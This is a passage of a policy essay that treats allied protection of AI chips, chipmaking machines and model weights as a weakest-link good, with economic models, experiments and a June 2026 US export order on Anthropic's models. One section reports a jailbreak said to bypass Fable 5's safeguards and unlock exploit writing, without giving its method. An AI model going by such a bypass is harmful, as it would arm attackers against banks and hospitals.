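The first ally gains 32 from the move to 6, so it would pay up to 32 alone. The second ally may then contribute nothing. Contributions to a payment add up, so the payers can free ride on each other, which the weakest-link rule otherwise discourages. In the example, this prevents a deal only if the chance of detection is between 20% and 25%, when the payment needed is more than the first ally would make alone. If the allies split the payment in proportion to their gains, the first would pay four fifths.

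The payers may also be able to protect themselves without the ally. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a citizen of Anarchia can build a dike around all of her own land instead of relying on her neighbour's. If two people split a square island in half, she needs a dike as long as three sides of the island. Her neighbour can use the inner part of her dike and needs two more sides, so they build five in total, when a dike around the whole island would take only four. Cooperation is cheaper, but she won't pay her neighbour more than it would cost to enclose her own land.

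An ally can similarly protect itself by replacing its cryptography or fixing its hospitals' software. If such measures helped the first ally as much as the move to 6 and cost it 15, it would not pay the third ally more than 15. The two payers' maximum combined offer would drop from 40 to 23, and they would need to detect cheating at least 35% of the time.

An offer of payment also gives allies a reason to understate their stakes. The second ally would willingly go to 6, but it stays at 2 as long as the third ally does, so nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour. If the second ally convinced the first that its stake was also 2, it could ask for 8 as well. The first ally would then pay 16 in total, half of it to an ally that needed no payment. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, mention this kind of misrepresentation as a problem that arises when countries differ,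 and set it aside by assuming that countries are identical.

### Money or help in kind

The third ally in the example does little because it doesn't much care, but another ally might do little because it is poor. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, consider two countries that want the same things and differ only in wealth, and ask whether a selfish rich country should give money to the poor one.

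Under the weakest-link rule, a rich country should often give money to a poorer ally. The poor country spends part of the gift on the shared good, which raises the level of protection for both. The rich country gains if the extra protection is worth more to it than what it would otherwise have bought. If contributions add up instead, a gift changes nothing, provided both countries contribute and are equally good at producing the shared good. The poor country contributes more by the amount of the gift, and the rich country contributes less by the same amount. If only the largest contribution counts, the gift makes the rich country worse off.

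The case for paying allies is stronger for chipmaking machines and model weights than for smuggled chips, because total protection against smuggling is closer to the sum of the allies' efforts. Jayaraman and Kanbur find that a gift can still help when efforts add together, if the recipient is more efficient than the donor. Money for stopping smugglers should therefore go to the ally that can stop a chip most cheaply, whether or not it is the most careless.

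How much richer a donor must be for a gift to benefit both sides depends on how their contributions combine. Nakagawa's *Weaker-link公共財の自発的供給下における個人間資金移転の効果* (2005) describes a 1993 analysis by Cornes of two people whose shared good is √(g₁g₂), a softened version of the minimum of their contributions, g₁ and g₂. A gift from the richer person benefits both only if she has at least three times the other's income. Under the strict minimum, with the same preferences, twice the income would be enough. If a careful ally's efforts partly make up for a careless ally's lapses, the careful ally has less reason to pay.

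Under certain circumstances, such gifts "involve no altruism on the part of donors", as Vicary wrote in 1990 (quoted in Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007, *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*). A donor can give money or give in kind, by contributing directly to the recipient's part of the shared good. Vicary and Sandler found in 2002 that money can leave both countries better off when the two are equally efficient. They may not be equally efficient for AI, since a country that already runs well-guarded data centres is probably better at protecting one than a country that is just starting.

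Lei and colleagues tested the choice with 140 students in New Zealand, who played 30 rounds in pairs of one rich and one poor player. In each round, players could first make unconditional gifts, then chose how much to contribute to a shared good. The lower of their two totals set the level of the good.

In one version, the rich student had 8.25 tokens and the poor one had 1.75. Without a gift, the best they could do was a shared level of 1, with payoffs of 19 for the rich student and 9 for the poor one. If the rich student gave away 3 tokens, they could reach a level of 3, with payoffs of 27 and 25. In the other version, they had 6.25 and 3.75 tokens, and a gift of 1 token allowed the same level and payoffs. The theory predicted a level of 3 in every case, whether the gift was money or help in kind. The table gives the average level over the last 20 rounds.

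| Tokens of the rich and poor student | Gifts of money | Gifts in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

The two kinds of gift were about the same size, so the differences come from how the pairs used them. Money did worse when the poor student was very poor, because the recipients spent some of it on themselves. Help in kind did worse when the two students were closer in wealth, because the pair's contributions often didn't match, which wasted part of the effort.

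When rich students could choose, they preferred to give in kind, by 264 gifts to 34 in the more unequal version and 212 to 67 in the more equal one. In the more equal version, this was usually a mistake. Lei and colleagues suggest that donors like to control how their gifts are used. A government that has to defend foreign aid to its voters would probably want the same control.

With an unconditional gift of money, the third ally in the earlier example would still stop at 2 because its stake is low. But the first ally could raise security at the third ally's sites itself. If it faced the same costs as the third ally, going from 2 to 6 would cost it 6²/2 − 2²/2 = 16. That is twice the payment needed with perfect detection, because the third ally gets 8 of benefit from the increase without paying for it. However, the first ally doesn't have to detect cheating, because it knows what its own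 engineers have done. If the chance of detecting cheating is q, the payment has to be 8/q, so doing the work directly is cheaper when q is below one half. The third ally will keep up its own effort of 2 as long as it doesn't expect the first ally to make up for any reduction.

Help in kind works quite well for protecting model weights, since an ally could supply locked hardware, train guards or stage attempted thefts to test security. It works less well for export controls. An American team can install scanners in another country's port, but only that country's officers can seize what the scanners find.

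### Rewarding everyone for coordinating

The allies may be stuck at a low level of containment only because each expects the others to be careless. In that case, a payment has to get them all to improve containment at the same time, but it doesn't have to compensate anyone for a loss.

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested this with groups of four students acting as employees of a firm. In each of 30 rounds, each student chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost the student 5 points, and every member earned a bonus for each hour worked by the student who chose the fewest. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points an hour, so going from 0 to 10 hours cost a student 50 points and earned back 60 if everyone else did the same. By the tenth round, the lowest choice was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

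The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 of the groups. Ten rounds later, 33 of those groups had a higher minimum than before. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve in this way. Of the 38 groups whose minimum had been stuck at zero before the raise, 15 had all four members working the full 40 hours, but 11 were still at zero.

Large raises did no better than small ones. Of the groups that had been stuck at zero effort, 7 of 24 reached full effort at a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 at the two smaller bonuses. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal that it was time to increase effort. In the groups that recovered, several members usually increased their effort sharply at once and led the others to follow.

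A temporary increase in the bonus also worked. When the experimenters cut the bonus from 14 to 10 after ten rounds, average minimum effort rose slightly. When they cut it back to 6, effort fell sharply in some groups but stayed above its original level on average. Waiting twenty rounds before raising the bonus made the increase only a little less effective.

If allied governments resemble these groups, a modest fund announced at a summit might get them all to tighten their controls, and they could later let the fund lapse. But the students all had the same costs and all received the bonus, so the experiment provides little evidence about an ally that wants less protection than the others. In the example, the third ally would go back to 2 as soon as its payments stopped. The students could also see how hard each of the others had worked. Brandts and Cooper report that groups were much less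 likely to recover in a related experiment where students saw only the lowest effort, and allies usually know even less about each other's efforts than those students did.

A later experiment comes closer to the third ally's position. In *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006) gave the members of some groups different costs. In one version, an hour of effort cost one member 1 point and the other three 9 points each. At the starting bonus of 8, those three lost money on every hour they worked, whatever the others did. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 14, which made effort worthwhile for everyone if all took part. Groups like this eventually improved about as much as groups in which everyone had the same cost. A reward can therefore get members to contribute even if they previously had good reason not to, at least while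 it lasts.

Brandts and colleagues found that the early leaders of the recovery were the members with the most common cost in their group. They had expected the members with the lowest costs to lead. Washington's example may therefore have less influence than that of several middle-sized allies moving together.

### Aid after the war

From 1948 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan to help it recover from the war. The aid had many purposes, but it also made export controls affordable by reducing Western Europe's need to trade with the East, even before the Battle Act tied aid to compliance with those controls.

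This influence faded as Europe recovered and its trade with the East outgrew the aid. The decline in aid was not the only cause of Britain's break over the China list in 1957, since the end of the Korean War had also made the allies less worried. But the aid was bound to become less adequate as the cost of complying grew. If that cost grows by 10 percent a year, a fixed payment that starts at twice what an ally needs will be too small after about seven years.

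ASML's cost of complying is falling, so a payment that was too small to interest the Dutch in 2023 might do more to persuade them now, but money would not address their objection to taking orders from Washington.

### Waivers and access to chips

Washington has mostly rewarded its partners with permissions, which don't need money from Congress. When it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it allowed Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to keep supplying their own factories there for a year, and later made the permissions open-ended. In 2025 it decided to withdraw them at the end of the year, and then issued licences covering only 2026.

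A waiver like this rewards an ally by exempting it from part of the control. The machines still go to China, but a Korean or Taiwanese company runs them, which is safer than selling them to a Chinese chipmaker. The change to yearly licences makes the reward easier to withhold but also less valuable. Suppose a waiver is worth 10 a year to an ally. If there is a 10% chance each year that Washington will withdraw it, its expected total value is 100, ignoring interest. If the chance is 50%, the value falls to 20. A company will not give up its Chinese customers for good in return for a waiver that may last only a year.

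The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to Park, it gave trusted allies broader access to American technology and tightened restrictions on countries through which chips might leak. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but their governments could raise the limits through agreements with Washington, and data-centre companies could import more by meeting American security standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how much the offer of more chips would have improved security.

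Washington has since made similar bargains one country at a time. In May 2025 it announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That November the Commerce Department allowed Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, an Emirati one, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. In return, the companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

Chips are an attractive form of payment because the payer earns money from the sale. They can also be delivered in instalments, so Washington can stop the next shipment if an inspection goes badly. But chips are also one of the things the coalition is trying to guard. Suppose a country has 20,000 advanced chips and loses 20% of them, or 4,000, to smuggling. In return for better security it gets another 80,000, and its loss rate falls to 5%. It now loses 5,000 chips, even though it has kept its side of the bargain.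 With five times as many chips, its loss rate would have to fall below 4% for the deal to reduce smuggling.

### Costs that China imposes

An ally that restricts trade with China may face burdens beyond lost sales. Park argued in June 2026 that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven burdens of its controls if it wants allied cooperation to last. He added that reported disagreements within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China make the diplomacy harder, and a payment can't easily offset that difficulty.

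Applying Park's principle requires deciding which costs to compensate. Compensating every lost sale would be very expensive and would encourage firms to exaggerate their losses. In the three-ally example, the second ally also bears a cost when the level rises from 2 to 6, but that ally needs no payment because it gains more than it spends. The payers would do better to compensate only allies whose costs exceed their benefits, but allies have reason to hide this information.

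Retaliation is easier to observe. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. The United States blacklisted Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia itself in September 2025.

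The Dutch government then used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, suspended its chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70 percent of the chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, and within weeks Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might close. China relaxed its ban in November, after the trade truce that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

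Tan writes that the American rule left Dutch industry exposed to Chinese retaliation with no coordinated response from the allies. The case is an imperfect example of an ally suffering for its loyalty, because the Dutch government denied that it had seized Nexperia under American pressure. But according to court documents, Dutch officials had told the company that it might get an American exemption if it removed its chief executive. Nexperia's chips also have little to do with frontier AI. The case still matters for the coalition because China could hurt European carmakers over a dispute about something else, and nobody had agreed to share the cost.

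The allies could promise to cover such losses when they occur. Suppose complying brings a 10% chance each year of Chinese retaliation that would cost the third ally 50. Its expected cost of moving to 6 then rises from 8 to 13, and the payment it needs rises to 13/q. The other two can afford that only if they would detect cheating at least a third of the time. If they promise to cover the loss instead, the payment goes back to 8/q and the promise costs them 5 a year on average. A 23% chance of detection is then enough. The promise costs less than the larger payment because Beijing has no reason to punish an ally that quietly keeps selling, so the money goes only to an ally that has complied.

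Tan goes further and proposes that the allies answer retaliation against any one of them by jointly restricting goods that China needs, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. If that deterred Beijing, it would cost less than compensation. However, a single ally that kept selling those goods could undermine the response, which makes the deterrent another weakest-link good. Tan also suggests that allies invest together in chip packaging outside China, because the first country to move its supply chains bears the cost while the others wait. This would take years, but it would reduce the harm China could do even if an ally later backed out of its promises.

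### Whether payments reward laxity

Paying the least careful ally looks unfair to those that were careful from the start, and it may encourage them to be less careful. A related problem in economics is the Samaritan's dilemma. *Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers* (Glazer and Kondo, 2012) describes how someone who expects help from a generous person may make little effort to earn a living, which can leave people worse off than if nobody were generous.

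An ally could exploit the coalition's generosity at little loss to itself. Suppose the third ally spends a year at level 1 to suggest that its stake is only 1. Its payoff falls from 2 to 1.5 that year. An ally with a stake of 1 would need a payment of 12.5 a year to move to level 6, so if the bluff succeeds, the third ally gets an extra 4.5 every year. The other two lose 15 between them during the year of the bluff.

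Refusing to pay on principle can also leave the first ally worse off. With perfect detection, it could pay the whole 8 and still be 24 better off every year. The coalition can reduce the incentive to bluff by paying every ally on the same terms for the level it reaches, rather than for how much it improves. If any ally that reaches 6 gets 8, the second ally receives the money without pretending not to care, and the third gains nothing by first lowering its standards.

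Equal terms double what the first ally pays for the same move, from 8 to 16. They also require better inspections. If the payers detect cheating with probability q, the first ally has to offer 8/q to each of the other two. It then breaks even when q is one half, compared with one quarter if it paid only the third ally.

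## Who should belong to the coalition

If the allies can neither pressure their least careful member to comply nor afford to pay it to do so, they can try to form a coalition without it. In the example with stakes of 12, 6 and 2, all three allies settle at a level of 2 because ally 3 won't go higher. Without ally 3, the other two can settle at 6, which raises ally 1's payoff from 22 to 54 and ally 2's from 10 to 18.

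This works only if ally 3 no longer has anything to leak. Suppose it gets the capability from somewhere else and guards it at level 2. The shared level is then 2 again while allies 1 and 2 still guard at 6, so their payoffs fall to 6 and −6. Once they noticed, they would cut their effort back to 2, where they started.

Ally 3 might get the capability without the others finding out. Let r be the chance of this. At a level of 6, ally 1 can expect 54 − 48r and ally 2 can expect 18 − 24r. Leaving ally 3 out therefore benefits ally 1 if r is below two thirds, but it benefits ally 2 only if r is below one third. Ally 2 might hedge by doing less, because if r is one third, it expects 12 at a level of 4 and only 10 at a level of 6.

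Ally 3 may not mind being left out. With nothing to guard, it spends nothing on security but still benefits from the safety the others provide, so its payoff is 2 × 6 = 12, compared with 2 as a member. Exclusion hurts it only if it also loses access to something valuable, such as chips, models or sales. Let A be the value of that access. If the others threaten to exclude ally 3 unless it raises its security to 6, it gets A − 6 by complying and 12 by refusing, so it complies only if A is more than 18.

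Excluding some allies from the coalition would not be useful. Washington can stop sending chips to a country that hosts data centres, but it can't take lithography away from the Netherlands. Leaving the Dutch out would only free ASML to sell to anyone it liked. Exclusion is therefore useful against allies that receive a capability. Economists have studied these allies separately from those that will matter whether or not they join.

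### When outsiders still count

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) analyses agreements in which a country that stays out still counts towards the minimum, as the Netherlands would. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the effort that maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

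Countries with the same costs and stakes need no agreement, because they already want the same level of protection. When countries differ, an agreement can raise that level only if it includes the country that wants the least protection. Without payments, that country would do better to leave, so no agreement that raises the level is stable. With payments, Caparrós and Finus prove that there is always at least one stable agreement that raises it.

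In the example, that agreement can include all three allies. Their payoffs total 66.7 at the jointly optimal level of about 6.7. If ally 1 left, the other two would settle on a level of 4 and ally 1 would get 40. If ally 2 left, the level would be 6 and ally 2 would get 18. If ally 3 left, the level would drop to 2 and ally 3 would get 2. These amounts total 60, which is less than 66.7, so the agreement can give every ally more than it would get by leaving. To keep the others in, ally 1 would have to pay them at least 11.1, nearly all of it to ally 3, which would leave ally 1 with at most 46.7.

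The result depends on how the stakes are spread. The three groups in the table have the same total stake of 20.

| Stakes | Level without an agreement | What a full agreement adds to the total payoff | What is left after giving each ally what it could get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4 and 4 | 4 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 12, 6 and 2 | 2 | 32.7 | 6.7 |
| 9, 9 and 2 | 2 | 32.7 | −4.1 |

When two allies have stakes of 9 and ally 3 has a stake of 2, either of the first two could leave and let the other pay ally 3, so the full agreement can't give both of them enough to stay. A smaller agreement, in which one of them pays ally 3 and the other benefits without paying, is stable at a containment level of 5.5.

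Caparrós and Finus find that agreements are most stable when one country cares far more than the rest and no country cares far less. They also find that countries tend to gain the least from such agreements, as in the top row of the table, because they would have done fairly well without one.

Because the United States has more at stake in the rivalry with China than its allies do, an agreement is easier to sustain, provided Washington is willing to pay. If Japan and Germany came to care as much about that rivalry, each of the three countries might wait for another to pay.

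The theory assumes that countries will find the best level open to them. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) reports experiments in which groups could form an institution but did not reach the best outcome, although several standard theories predicted that they would. The only model that fitted the results allowed for people making mistakes.

### When people choose their partners

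A country that only receives chips or models, by contrast, has little to leak if nobody supplies it. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, tested this case with students in Maastricht. In each of 30 rounds, the students chose an effort level from 1 to 7, with the payoffs from van Huyck's experiment. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, students also chose their partners each round, and two students played together only if both agreed. The level that counted for a student was then the lowest effort among her partners and herself.

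Students earned proportionately less with fewer partners, so excluding people carried a penalty. Suppose a student in a group of eight chose 7. If one of the others chose 1 and the rest chose 7, she earned 10 points by playing with everybody and 111 by dropping the one who chose 1. If two of the others chose 6 and the rest chose 7, she earned 110 by playing with everybody and 93 by dropping the two. Students who dropped somebody lost points in that round in just over half of cases.

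The table gives averages over all 30 rounds.

| Group | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 students, no choice of partners | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 students, free choice | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 students, no choice of partners | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 students, free choice | 6.83 | 5.41 |

Exclusion was common at first and then almost disappeared. In the groups of 24 with free choice of partners, the share of possible pairs that played together fell from 88 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the third. From the eleventh round on, it never fell below 97 percent. Students who had contributed less than the person who dropped them raised their effort more than 70 percent of the time, and the others then took them back. One student kept returning to low effort, and some of the group eventually excluded that student permanently.

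The result for large groups is more striking because no earlier remedy had worked in groups of that size. There were only three large groups of each kind, but the gap between the two kinds was enormous. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that the effect persisted despite changes in what students knew about one another, and even when exclusion cost the excluded student nothing.

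In these experiments, an excluded student could do no further harm to those who had excluded her, but an ally that already has a copy of a model's weights, or a warehouse of chips, can still leak them after the others stop dealing with it. The threat of exclusion would therefore be more effective if the coalition made it before delivering anything, or withheld future deliveries that the ally badly wanted.

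The students also knew what they had done wrong and how to get back in. In June 2026 the United States excluded its allies without giving them either piece of information.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, with a small group of companies and agencies so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing. The EU received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation and about two months after the American organisations.

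Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the public version of a more capable model, Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. According to Mayer Brown, a US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave users the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic says they never told it why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

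On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The partners' cyber defenders lost access along with everyone else, and the EU lost the access it had been offered days earlier. Talks in Washington on 15 June ended without agreement. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

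On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). DW reported that Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to Mythos to more organisations, including foreign ones.

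### Whether the order was justified

The government had a serious reason to act. If the jailbreak worked as described, anyone with an account could have used Fable 5 to attack banks or hospitals, and each day of access would have made an attack more likely. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the department grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence services. Because Anthropic had not released the weights, the government could still stop people from using the model while experts examined the flaw.

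Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and identify its flaws. It added that defenders do this routinely and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find such flaws. If so, the order kept little from attackers, because they could have switched to another model the same day.

Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the model. The suspected weakness was in safeguards built by an American company, and no ally had been careless. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while a British agency looking for holes in its own systems would have had no reason to use it. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted to stop the release for everyone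 and used export controls because they were available.

That would make the order less of an insult to the allies, but its legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers.

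Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, concede that a model like Mythos could help a hostile actor if its safeguards failed. Their main objection is that foreign governments and firms now know that their access to American AI can be cut off overnight, and will look for alternatives. They add that the order kept many of the laboratories' own engineers from using their best models, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because foreign-born engineers who had become American citizens kept their access.

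### How the allies reacted

The shutdown angered European politicians. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and others, including Jordan Bardella of France and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands, joined the calls for AI that Europe controls. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, disagreed, saying Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak.

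Governments reacted more calmly. In the last full week of June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments signed on to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. He added that European laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for partners to be included in the process so that everyone would apply similar standards.

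Shamir judged on 19 June that the shutdown had done Europe little harm. GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 for most purposes, open models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. A longer ban would have done more harm, especially to defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

Some suppliers tried to profit from the order. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. In Japan, Sakana offered what it called "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The advertising was surely a response, but developers can't build a model overnight, so these projects must have started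 before the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026, but most of that rise came before the June order. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think also use Qwen, a Chinese model. This broader evidence doesn't show an ally dropping an American model because of the order either.

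Plans for domestic models are slightly better evidence. British companies including BAE Systems announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission proposed more support for European computing and open-source tools. RUSI thinks the cut-off strengthened this push but doubts the plans will produce real independence. They will also take years. Shamir notes that Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget.

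The order may have weakened the threat of exclusion. Suppose access to American AI is worth 20 to ally 3, enough to persuade it to reach a level of 6. If ally 3 expects to lose that access a fifth of the time whatever it does, access is worth only 16 on average, and it will no longer comply. According to Axios, Commerce has kept the power to withdraw access again.

### Who could block, enforce and benefit

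Several proposals would replace such improvised decisions with agreed membership. The table compares three of them with the kind of list Washington used on 26 June.

| Design | Who can block a decision | Who enforces it | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty based on the Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member | Each member, through its own licences | Common rules and information about one another's exports |
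| A group of six chip-equipment suppliers | No agreed rule, but a sole supplier's government in practice | Each member, with American pressure behind it | Equal rules for competing firms and perhaps better trade terms |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Inspectors, by refusing certification | Countries that export chips | Advanced chips |
| An American list of trusted partners | Washington | Washington and the AI companies | Access to the most capable models |

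The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, can add to the shared control list only by consensus, so any one of them can keep an item off it. Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, according to Just Security. Each member also decides for itself whether to license a sale, so the laxest member can still allow sales of listed items.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* mentions calls to turn Wassenaar into a treaty aimed openly at Russia and China. Since Russia is a member, the allies would have to start a new organisation to do this. They would also have to decide what members could veto. A veto over individual sales, like CoCom's, favours the strictest member, but a veto over what goes on the control list favours the laxest. If three members want strictness levels of 8, 6 and 1, a list that needs everyone's agreement will be set at 1. A majority vote would set it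 at 6, but the country that wanted 1 would still be responsible for enforcing the list at its own border.

The main argument against reviving CoCom is that its controls would expand. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how American officials moved from controlling products to controlling the knowledge of how to make them. By the late 1970s the Pentagon had a list covering 15 broad areas of technology. The Bucy Report of 1976, the basis for the list, even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using such computers would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. As controls spread, they become harder to enforce and allies lose more trade, so more allies defect. In this view, a new regime would be less likely to succeed than CoCom was, because China is a less obvious threat to the allies and a far bigger customer than the Soviet Union was.

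This objection is strong against a broad regime but weaker against a narrow one. Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, starting with chipmaking equipment. Six members are enough because the group only has to include every supplier of one essential machine that China can't replace. But Just Security hopes the group will eventually control the whole chip supply chain, the kind of growth that undermined CoCom.

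Members would get some benefits in return. American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose the same sales under the same rules, and chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's machines. Washington could add trade benefits. Its trade agreement with Taiwan already offers better access to the American market in exchange for Taiwan writing the foreign direct product rule into its own law.

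Just Security also argues that if allies matched US controls, Washington would have no reason to apply its rules abroad, and China would lose its legal ground for punishing companies that obey them. Beijing might find another ground, since it cut off Nexperia's chips over a Dutch government decision. Countries that refused to match the controls would face the MATCH Act, which the Dutch are resisting.

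*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making membership depend on inspection. Countries would regulate their own AI companies, for instance by requiring notice of large training runs, better protection of weights and audits of data centres. An international agency would inspect these arrangements, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Registered serial numbers and random audits would show whether the chips had been moved.

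This comes closest to the Maastricht experiments, because an excluded country would know why it had failed and how to get back in. It also withholds chips, which countries need repeatedly because each generation replaces the last. According to Belfield's figures, exclusion would work better here than with most nuclear goods. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies.

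The United States would be the hardest member to discipline, because American companies design most of the chips and the inspectors could hardly cut off the main supplier. The allies that make the chips and the chipmaking machines could try to discipline it, but doing so would badly hurt them. Belfield also assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing enormous data centres, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. A chip agreement also does nothing about models that anyone can download.

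### Using a model without holding it

A country can benefit from a model without holding a copy of its weights. European agencies wanted Mythos to search their own software for flaws. They could do this through a paid connection while the weights stayed with Anthropic, which would not create another copy for thieves to steal.

The coalition could therefore keep very few copies of the weights and let many allies use the models. Belfield similarly suggests that the United States and its allies pool their largest training runs at a few heavily guarded facilities. But the government with authority over whoever holds the weights can cut off everyone else, and building data centres in Europe wouldn't prevent this. The June letter applied to foreigners wherever the computers were.

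Allies would have more reason to accept this if they knew the terms. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what a country can do if it is denied access. The June order specified none of this.

Allies also have some bargaining power, since American laboratories rely on their chips and machines. Allies might ask for 30 days' notice before losing access, which is longer than the June episode lasted. But in a real emergency, that would leave a dangerous flaw open for a month. It would be safer to agree in advance on a list of allied defenders who keep access while everyone else waits. Washington made such a list for American organisations in two weeks.
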